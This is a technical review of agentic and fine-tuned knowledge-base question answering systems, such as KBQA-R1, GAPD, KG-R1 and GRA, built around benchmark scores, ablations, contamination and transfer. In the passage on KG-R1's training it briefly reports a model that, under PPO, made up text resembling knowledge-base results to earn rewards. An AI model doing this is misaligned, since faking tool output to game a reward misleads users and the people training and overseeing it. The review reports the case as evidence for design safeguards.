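In PPoGA, one component divides the question into steps and predicts the result of each, and another queries the KB. If a step's result is unsatisfactory, the system tries another path, and after repeated failures it writes a new plan. PPoGA scores 2.3 points higher than PoG at the i.i.d. level and 2.6 points higher at the compositional level, but only 0.6 points higher at the zero-shot level. Jeon and colleagues report no tests with individual parts removed, so it is unclear whether the new plans account for the gains.

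PPoGA's score of 82.3 on new domains is not directly comparable with the 71.8 for TIARA with GAIN, a fine-tuned model, because the first is Hits@1 and the second is EM for the logical form. EM is much stricter, since naming one of several correct answers can be enough for Hits@1. TIARA with GAIN has a zero-shot F1 of 77.8, but F1 is also stricter than Hits@1. *CoG* mixes the two kinds of score in the same way.

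### What does training on GrailQA add?

In the 2026 comparison, GAPD leads Claude by 25.2 points at the i.i.d. level, 18.2 at the compositional level and 6.8 at the zero-shot level. A general skill, such as using the query tools well, should help at every level. GAPD's lead is about 18 points larger at the i.i.d. level than at the zero-shot level, probably because of familiarity with GrailQA's own patterns. However, GAPD's scores are for the whole validation set and Claude's are for the small sample.

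Some of that familiarity, such as knowing which relation stores a person's birthplace, would help any service built on Freebase, but some is knowledge of GrailQA's conventions, which helps only on that dataset.

Partly correct answers give some evidence about the second kind. EM here is the share of questions for which a model returns exactly the right set of answers, so F1 is higher than EM when a model returns only some of the right answers. At the i.i.d. level, the difference is 16 points for GLM-5 and 6 to 9 points for the other three prompted models. At the zero-shot level, it is 2 to 7 points. For GAPD, it is about 1 point at both levels.

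At the i.i.d. level, the prompted models thus often find the right part of the KB but return too many or too few answers. This could happen if the reference query restricts the answer to a class that the question only implies, or if the model makes an ordinary mistake. In one of Sun and colleagues' training examples, the question was about islands larger than a given size, but the model's query also matched islands of exactly that size.

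Results on other datasets suggest that GAPD's advantage over prompted models depends on having relevant training questions. Its lead over the best prompted model is 13.2 points on GrailQA and 9.4 on WebQSP, but only 1.8 on GraphQuestions, whose training set covers few of the schema items tested. Kimi-K2.5 scored 53.3 on GraphQuestions. The sample included only 100 examples from that dataset, so the prompted models could be ahead.

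KB-Binder's results show that a model can gain much of the i.i.d. advantage from its prompt. They don't show how much of that advantage comes from the dataset's conventions, because similar examples supply both those conventions and the names of the needed relations. The tools in the 2026 comparison already display relation names, so adding similar training questions to those prompts would come closer to isolating the effect of the conventions, particularly if the i.i.d. scores rose and the zero-shot scores didn't.

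### Have the models already seen the questions?

Large models learn from web data, which may include the benchmarks that researchers use to test them. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, examined how much this matters for queries to Wikidata. They tested 11 open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt. For "Who developed Skype?", the prompts contained:

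- only the question and an instruction to write a query for Wikidata;
- the same, plus the correct identifiers with their labels (Q40984 for Skype and P178 for developer);
- the question and labels, but with random numbers in place of the identifiers and no mention of Wikidata.

The table shows the percentage of correct queries on QALD-9-plus for six of the models.

| Model | Question only | Real identifiers | Random numbers |
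|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 45 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 56 | 50 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1 | 52 | 33 |
| Mistral-Large (123B) | 6 | 61 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 40 | 35 |

Every model in the table did worse with random numbers, even though the prompt included everything needed to write the query. Some queries contained real Wikidata identifiers that the prompt had not supplied. In a question about Jupiter's moons, for example, a model used P2067, Wikidata's code for mass. Gashkov and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on memorized data instead of reasoning, and that results on well-known datasets are unlikely to carry over fully to a private KB.

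There is good evidence that the models memorized identifiers, but it doesn't show that they memorized the test questions. If they had stored the questions with their queries, they should have done better when given only the question. Remembering identifiers such as P2067 also helps with real questions about Wikidata, though it is useless for a company's own KB.

The random numbers also made the task harder because they all had the same prefix. Wikidata uses different prefixes for entities and relations, so without them the model had to tell the two apart from their labels. This may explain some of the loss.

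Size seems to help. With random numbers, Qwen 2.5 7B lost two thirds of its correct answers, the 14B model about 40% and the 72B model only 11%. Larger models may therefore adapt better to an unfamiliar vocabulary when given the right items. However, the 32B model produced almost no valid queries with any prompt. The researchers compressed all the models to fit their hardware, which may have affected some more than others.

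Their other comparison is less convincing. They repeated the test on 155 questions from MCWQ, a rarely used Wikidata dataset. The best model answered 15% correctly with real identifiers, and no model exceeded about 1% with random numbers. They attribute the low scores to a lack of memorization. To rule out poor wording as the cause, they had GPT-4o rewrite 140 questions, which made little difference. But MCWQ's questions often combine many conditions, which could explain the low scores without any difference in memorization.

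Data contamination is a real risk for GrailQA, but it has not been measured. The dataset has been public since 2021, and *OpCredit* (2026) reports that its files are available under an open licence. T5 predates GrailQA, so TIARA can have learned the dataset only through fine-tuning. The training data of the 2026 models, including the Llama model behind GAPD, could include GrailQA's training and validation questions with their logical forms. The test set is safer because its reference annotations are not public, but the 2026 comparison used the validation set.

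The four prompted models do much worse at the i.i.d. level than at the zero-shot level, which is some evidence against heavy memorization of the training set. The i.i.d. questions resemble the training questions most closely, so a model that had memorized the training questions should do best at that level. The models could still have memorized the validation questions themselves, which could raise the scores at all three levels.

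Researchers who train their own models can at least check the data they add for overlap with the test data. *OpCredit*, for example, removed training questions from WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions that shared a source question with the test data. Users of a commercial model can't check its original training data this way.

Large models released since mid-2026 appear to have no published GrailQA scores, though papers that are not mainly about KBQA may report some. Recent methods, such as *OpCredit* and the one by Gao and colleagues, still train models on GrailQA. Newer models may well beat the four tested so far, but their training data is also more likely to include the public GrailQA files. A convincing test would use GrailQA's test set or questions written after the model's training ended.

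## Does checking each step against the knowledge base help?

In agentic KBQA, a model builds its query one action at a time, and a program runs each action on the KB and shows the model the result. GAPD, the best of these systems, scores 5.1 F1 points lower on GrailQA's new domains than on its familiar questions, while TIARA scores 10.5 points lower on the same validation set. But GAPD is given the correct entities for each question and TIARA has to find them, so checking each step may explain only part of GAPD's higher accuracy.

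### Why single-pass queries are brittle

A model that writes a whole logical form at once has to make every choice before it gets any results. A misspelled relation or a missing bracket can stop the query from running, and a relation that exists in the knowledge base but is wrong for the question can produce a false answer. If a query needs five choices and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole query is right only about 77% of the time.

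KB-Coder avoided most malformed logical forms but gained little F1, so syntax errors matter less than wrong relations. Gao and colleagues found that a mistake in the first step almost always led to a wrong logical form. If the model were given the results of its first step, it might catch such a mistake, for example when the step returns games instead of designers.

Pangu (Gu, Deng and Su, *Don't Generate, Discriminate*, 2023) avoids invalid queries by having a program, not the language model, write the query. The program starts from the linked entities and uses the KB to list the valid ways to extend the query by one step. For the Dark Sun question, these would include following the relation to the game's designers or the one to its developer. The language model scores the candidates, the program keeps the best few and extends them, and the process repeats until the query is complete.

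Gu and colleagues' older Ranking model also scores candidate queries, but it needs the full list in advance, which limits it to two relations. Pangu extends only promising candidates, so it can build queries with more relations. It also transferred better than TIARA in Patidar and colleagues' tests. It can still rank a wrong query first, because a valid extension may not fit the question.

### Six actions and a check on each relation

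*KBQA-R1* (2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, lets the language model propose the steps and uses the KB to check them. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, has six actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Find_relation | Follows a relation from an entity or an earlier result |
| Merge | Keeps what two results, or a result and a class, have in common |
| Order | Picks the members with the largest or smallest value |
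| Compare | Keeps members whose value is above or below a number |
| Time_constraint | Restricts a result to a given time |
| Count | Counts the members of a result |

In each turn, the model generates reasoning and one or more actions. A program adds the actions to an S-expression, converts it to SPARQL and runs the query. The program then gives the model the entities that the query returned, and the model uses them to choose what to do next. The model has at most six turns.

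The model can still invent a relation name, so the program compares every proposed name with the relations that the current entity has in the KB. If r is the proposed name, R(e) the set of relations around entity e, and Sim a similarity score from a retrieval model, the program calculates

s = max over r′ in R(e) of Sim(r, r′).

What happens next depends on s:

- **At least 0.95:** the program runs the most similar real relation.
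- **From 0.3 to below 0.95:** it runs the most similar relation but also shows the model other candidates.
- **Below 0.3:** it rejects the action and lists relations that the entity has.

Sun and colleagues give an example from GAPD, which uses the same actions. When asked which time zones end daylight saving on the same day as the Atlantic zone, the model made up a relation name. The program replaced it with the real name, time.time_zone.day_dst_ends, and listed some alternatives.

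This check confirms that a relation exists near the entity, but not that it answers the question. In the Frostbite 2 question, a model might propose predecessor_engine when it needs successor_engine. If the entity has both relations, the proposed name matches exactly and the program runs the wrong relation. The model then has to detect the mistake from the result.

### One question, turn by turn

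*KBQA-R1* includes a full trace for a GrailQA question about which other short stories feature a character from "Doing Clarence a Bit of Good". The model receives the question and the entity for that story.

1. The model decides to find the story's characters and proposes the relation book.book_character.character_appearing. The program runs book.book_character.appears_in_stories instead, which returns one character, Reggie Pepper.
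2. The model follows book.short_story.characters from Reggie Pepper. This returns seven stories, including the one in the question.
3. The model merges this result with the class of short stories, which leaves the same seven.
4. The model reasons that the story named in the question should not be part of the answer. It removes that story and gives the other six, which match the reference answer exactly.

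The model makes the last exclusion itself, because none of the six actions can express it. The query returns seven stories, which would give a precision of 6/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.92. In this case the model improved on the query, but because it can change the results the database returns, a user who inspects the query can't be sure that it produced the final answer.

KBQA-o1, an earlier agentic system that also uses Llama 3.1 8B, failed on the same question. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore many possible sequences of actions, which a second model scores. According to *KBQA-R1*, neither model receives the KB's results during the search. On this question, KBQA-o1 followed the characters relation in the wrong direction, discarded that step, and finished with an expression that contained only the class of short stories, and the answer was empty.

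### Training a model to use the feedback

An untrained 8-billion-parameter model produces too many malformed actions and invented relations to learn efficiently from its own attempts. KBQA-R1 therefore starts with example traces from a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B. A program converts each training question's reference logical form into a sequence of correct actions. At each turn, the larger model receives the next correct action as a hint and writes the reasoning that leads to it, while the program runs the actions on the KB. The program then removes the hints, and the traces with a correct answer and a valid format become training data.

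With this help, 67% of the traces for GrailQA's training questions passed the filter, compared with 39% without it. The 8B model reached an F1 of 80.2 on GrailQA after fine-tuning on the traces produced with help, compared with 73.8 after fine-tuning on those produced without it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes five attempts at each training question, and the reward for each attempt is the answer's F1 plus, if the F1 is above zero, a bonus of up to 0.1 for correct formatting. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for the five. For example, if the attempts have F1 scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the average reward is 0.5, ignoring the bonus. The two correct attempts then get an advantage (reward minus average) of +0.5, the partly correct one gets 0, and the two failures get −0.5.

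Reinforcement learning also taught the model more of the KB's vocabulary. On WebQSP, the average similarity between the relation names the model proposed and the closest ones in the KB rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Credit for individual actions

This reward gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, so if the first action was right and the second was wrong, training discourages both. GAPD (Gold-Action Policy Distillation) uses the reference logical form to identify which action was wrong.

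First, a program runs the correct sequence of actions and records the entities it reaches after each step. It then looks for a step whose entities almost exactly match those the model has reached, meaning that the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union is at least 0.95. This match identifies the model's correct next action, even if the model took a different number of turns to reach those entities.

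Next, the same model scores the words it has just written, once with the usual prompt and once with the correct next action added. For each word or word piece y, the difference is

d = log p(y | prompt with the correct action) − log p(y | usual prompt).

Sun and colleagues limit d to between −2 and 2, multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the advantage of the whole attempt. Suppose the model gave the wrong relation a probability of 0.8, but only 0.2 once it saw the correct action. Then d is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and an advantage of −0.5 becomes about −1.19 for that word. In the question about islands larger than a given size, the strongest penalty fell on the model's choice of "at least" instead of "more than". If the model's action leads to the same entities as the correct one, GAPD adds no correction, so the model can still use a different route.

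Matching by entities was essential. When the researchers matched by position instead, pairing the model's second turn with the second correct action and so on, F1 on GrailQA fell to 81.2, below the 86.1 reached without corrections. The full method reached 89.5, and correcting only the first turn gave 87.9, more than half of the gain. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that most first mistakes occur in the first step. Using larger models as teachers helped less, with Qwen3 32B reaching an F1 of 87.2.

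The corrections made training on WebQSP take 12.4 hours instead of 8.2. They add no computation when the model answers a question, because GAPD uses the reference actions only during training.

### How far has the gap narrowed?

The table shows F1 on GrailQA's validation set. KnowCoder-A1, another agentic system, learns mainly from whether its answers are right, not by imitating correct action sequences.

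| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Drop from i.i.d. to zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 10.5 |
| KBQA-o1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 9.4 |
| KnowCoder-A1 | 81.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | −3.0 |
| KBQA-R1 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 6.3 |
| GAPD | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 | 5.1 |

GAPD outscores TIARA by 2.6 points on i.i.d. questions, 8.0 points on zero-shot questions and 12.2 points on compositional questions, which require the model to combine familiar schema items in a new way. Intermediate results may help most with compositional questions because they let the model check one part of a combination before adding the next.

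KBQA-R1 and GAPD both score lowest at the compositional level on the validation set. This isn't necessarily a change from TIARA, which also scored lowest at that level on the validation set, though not on the test set. Neither of the newer papers reports test scores, so the order might be different on the test set for their systems too.

KnowCoder-A1 does better on new domains than on familiar questions, as do the prompted models of 2026. KBQA-R1 leads it by 10.4 points at the i.i.d. level and 11.9 at the compositional level, but by only 1.1 at the zero-shot level. The models and training methods differ in several ways, but the lead probably shrinks partly because learning from reference actions mostly helps with questions that resemble the training set.

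Step-by-step querying also takes fewer model calls than it used to. These are the average numbers per question, with the prompted methods ToG and PoG for comparison. The figures for KBQA-R1 and KBQA-o1 come from samples of 200 questions.

| System | Model | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | GPT-4 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| PoG | GPT-4 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| KBQA-o1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 32.3 |
| KBQA-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.65 | 3.08 |

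On eight A100 GPUs, KBQA-R1 answers about 156 GrailQA questions per minute and KBQA-o1 about 6. Across three datasets, GAPD needs an average of 2.68 calls and KBQA-R1 needs 2.91.

### Is it the feedback or the training?

KBQA-R1 differs from TIARA in its model, its training and its use of feedback, so comparing their scores can't isolate any one of these. *KBQA-R1* also reports the F1 of versions with one part removed:

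| Version | WebQSP | GraphQuestions | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.4 | 53.8 | 86.1 |
| All actions written in a single turn | 63.2 | 34.1 | 49.8 |
| No check on proposed relations | 64.1 | 37.7 | 67.1 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, no reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 47.8 | 80.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, no fine-tuning on traces | 75.2 | 47.3 | 75.1 |

On GrailQA, the model's score drops by 36.3 points when it has to write all its actions without seeing any results. It drops by 5.9 points without reinforcement learning and by 11.0 without the example traces. Seeing results also matters more than either training stage on the other two datasets.

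The 36.3 points overstate what feedback adds to KBQA in general. TIARA writes its logical form in a single pass and still reaches 81.9 on the same questions, because a retriever first gives it the names and paths it needs. KBQA-R1 isn't given these in advance, so it has to get them from the KB during the conversation. The scores also aren't broken down by level, so they don't show whether feedback helps more on new domains.

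Another test in the same paper changes only how the models use the KB. Four prompted frontier models scored 11 to 18 points higher on average with KBQA-R1's actions than when they wrote SPARQL themselves. The models could see query results in both cases, so the benefit came from the simpler actions and the relation check.

A small model needs training as well as feedback. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a single tool, which takes a list of entities and a direction and returns the facts connected to them. They then trained it in two stages, much as with KBQA-R1, first on search traces from a 235-billion-parameter model and then with reinforcement learning. To produce the traces, the larger model was given the reference SPARQL query for each training question and followed its path with the search tool. The table shows the percentage of questions answered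 correctly. CWQ is ComplexWebQuestions.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KB, best of three prompts | 62.2 | 42.0 | 28.8 |
| Search tool, no training | 50.9 | 35.3 | 55.5 |
| Search tool, reinforcement learning only | 80.9 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| Search tool, traces only | 89.6 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| Search tool, both stages | 91.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

On WebQSP and CWQ, the untrained model answered less accurately with the search tool than from memory. The tool helped the untrained model only on GrailQA, whose subjects are more obscure. The example traces account for most of the improvement on all three datasets, which suggests that a small model first has to learn how to search.

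Reinforcement learning added 1.2 to 2.6 points and reduced the average number of searches. The model gets a reward only if its answer set exactly matches the reference, and the reward shrinks by 5% for each turn beyond a threshold, to a minimum of 30% of its full value. On correctly answered GrailQA questions, the average fell from 2.08 searches to 1.88. On CWQ, whose questions need longer paths, it fell from 4.98 to 4.80.

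### Correct entities and familiar questions

KBQA-R1, GAPD and Search-on-Graph-R1 all receive the correct topic entities, as is common in this line of research. This removes the step that accounted for nearly half of TIARA's errors.

This advantage could be worth roughly 8 points of F1 at most. TIARA's F1 on the validation set is 18.1 points short of perfect. If entity linking causes a similar share of that loss, correct entities could raise TIARA to about 90, slightly above GAPD's 89.5. This is an upper limit because some of those questions would still fail at a later step. Even so, the published scores don't establish that agentic systems are more accurate than TIARA when both are given the same entities.

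Entity-linking mistakes may also be harder for an agent to recover from. If KBQA-R1 received the state of Missouri instead of the Mo religion, its relation check would compare every proposal with Missouri's relations. An empty or strange result could reveal the mistake, but none of the model's six actions looks up another entity by name. Some questions name no entity, which leaves the search tool nowhere to start, so Sun, Hao and colleagues removed them from their GrailQA training data.

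The systems are also trained on questions from the same dataset they are tested on, which gives them a particular advantage at the i.i.d. and compositional levels. *KBQA-R1* compares its Hits@1 scores with those of PoG, which had no such training but used the much larger GPT-4:

| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoG with GPT-4 | 87.9 | 69.7 | 88.6 |
| KBQA-R1 | 91.2 | 80.1 | 86.7 |

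KBQA-R1 scores higher on familiar schema items but 1.9 points lower on new domains. Its training makes a small model competitive with a much larger one, but gives it no advantage in domains the training data doesn't cover.

GraphQuestions is a harder test because almost all its test questions contain an unseen schema item. KBQA-R1 reaches an F1 of 53.8 and GAPD 55.1. Both papers claim the best results on the dataset, but neither compares against Pangu, whose published score with T5-3B is 62.2.

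The scores may come from different versions of the test. KBQA-R1's test set has 2,658 questions, while Shu and Yu, whose comparison includes Pangu, count 2,395. The copy of Freebase also affects scores, as it did for TIARA. KBQA-R1, however, is given the correct entities, which should give it an advantage if Pangu had to link its own. The claim that KBQA-R1 or GAPD leads on GraphQuestions is doubtful until someone runs the systems on the same questions with the same KB and entity links.

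A shortage of training data may explain their low scores. KBQA-R1 produced example traces from 2,332 GraphQuestions training questions, and only 1,562 traces passed the filter. In Patidar and colleagues' test, Pangu did nearly as well on a sample of GraphQuestions after training on GrailQA alone. Training KBQA-R1 on GrailQA and testing it on GraphQuestions would show whether it also benefits from the larger dataset and how well its training transfers.

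### Does the skill transfer to other data?

Search-on-Graph-R1 doesn't answer this question, because it trains a separate model for each dataset and uses only Freebase. The method also worked with a different 4-billion-parameter model. The results do indicate how much training data such a model needs. Accuracy on GrailQA was the same with 2,700 training questions as with 8,700, so a new service might need a few thousand questions with reference queries. That is far more than the 100 examples that FuSIC-KBQA uses.

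*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests transfer directly with a system called KG-R1. Its model, Qwen 2.5 3B, has four actions. Two list the relations that lead into or out of an entity, and two list the entities at the other end of a chosen relation. These actions work on any KB made of such links, and the model doesn't need to know relation names in advance. The model can reach the end of any path of n relations in at most n + 1 actions, but it is limited to five turns. The actions don't count, sort or compare, so the model has to do these operations itself.

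In training, the model earns rewards on each turn for a valid format and a query that returns something, and on the whole attempt for finding and giving a correct answer. Removing the per-turn rewards lowered Hits@1 on WebQSP from 82.8 to 69.3, further evidence that rewarding single steps helps. When trained with PPO instead of the usual algorithm, the model sometimes made up text that looked like KB results in order to earn rewards. A step-by-step format therefore protects against false answers only if the program keeps real results separate from what the model writes.

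The researchers trained the model on WebQSP or CWQ, then connected it to other data without further training. The table compares its Hits@1 scores with those of PoG, which uses prompting, and RoG, which uses a fine-tuned model to plan its path. SimpleQuestions and GrailQA use Freebase, while T-REx and QALD-10en use Wikidata.

| System | Model | SimpleQuestions | GrailQA | T-REx | QALD-10en |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
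| KG-R1, trained on WebQSP | Qwen 2.5 3B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 83.4 | 42.0 |
| KG-R1, trained on CWQ | Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.3 | 64.8 | 80.1 | 34.7 |
| RoG | Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.0 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| PoG | Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.4 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 46.1 |
| PoG | Qwen3 235B | 67.9 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 52.6 |

KG-R1 transfers far better than RoG, although RoG scores 79.9 on WebQSP, nearly as high as KG-R1. Both learned from existing questions, but KG-R1 can look up the relations in a new KB while answering.

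KG-R1's advantage over prompted systems is less clear. The paper reports an average of 77.5 for the version trained on WebQSP, compared with 76.0 for PoG with the 235-billion-parameter model. But this average counts every question equally, and T-REx must make up at least 59% of the questions for the average to be that high. If each dataset counts equally, KG-R1 averages 65.8 and PoG with the larger model averages 69.3. On GrailQA and QALD-10en, even PoG with a 7-billion-parameter model scores higher than KG-R1.

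Still, KG-R1 needs little computation. It makes at most five model calls and generates about 309 tokens per WebQSP question, with an average response time of 6.4 seconds on one H100 GPU. The training questions came with small parts of Freebase, limited to facts within two relations of the relevant entities, so searching a full KB may be harder than in these tests.

KBQA-R1 reports a smaller transfer test, which replaces Freebase with Wikidata for WebQSP. Its Hits@1 fell from 88.2 to 77.3, while that of ToG with GPT-3.5 fell from 76.2 to 68.6. The trained model lost 3.3 points more but stayed ahead. Some of the loss probably occurred because annotators took WebQSP's answers from Freebase, and Wikidata may not contain them.

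A private company's data is a different kind of test because its vocabulary is unlikely to resemble that of Freebase or Wikidata. Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, built GRA, an agent that needs no training for a particular KB. Its seven general tools are modelled on those that coding agents use to explore files. With them, GRA can list items, read one in full, search by exact text or by meaning, run a database query, make notes and submit an answer.

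The researchers, who work for the industrial software company Oplit, tested GRA on 258 questions about a fictional bicycle factory. The factory's data consists of 64 tables and a graph of 235 nodes that explains its terms and rules. A program ran each query before a language model wrote the matching question, so every question is answerable. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by GRA, by an agent that searches ordinary text instead of the graph, and by an agent that receives all the documentation and table descriptions in its prompt.

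| Model | GRA | Text search | Everything in the prompt | Failed tool calls in GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, with reasoning | 88.4 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 87.6 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 77.5 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 78.7 | 78.3 | 81.0 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 10.2% |

With the best model, GRA scored 5.1 points higher than the agent that had everything in its prompt, but only 1.0 point higher than the agent that searched text. Looking up information selectively therefore seems to matter more than using the graph. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the agent with the full prompt could also run a query, see the result and try again.

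GPT-5 Nano scored 5.5 points lower with GRA than with the full prompt. It also misused the tools far more often than the other models did, so exploring step by step can lower accuracy when a model makes many such errors. The full prompt was only about 17,000 tokens long, but a full prompt would be impossible for a KB the size of Freebase, where a model needs either a retriever or tools like these.

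GRA needed 11 to 15 tool calls per question, about four to five times as many model calls as the trained KBQA-R1 needs on GrailQA, though the tasks differ. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy fell to 63.6% when GRA was limited to 10 calls, and it stopped improving once the limit reached about 30. GRA lets a company avoid collecting training questions, but it takes more computation per question.
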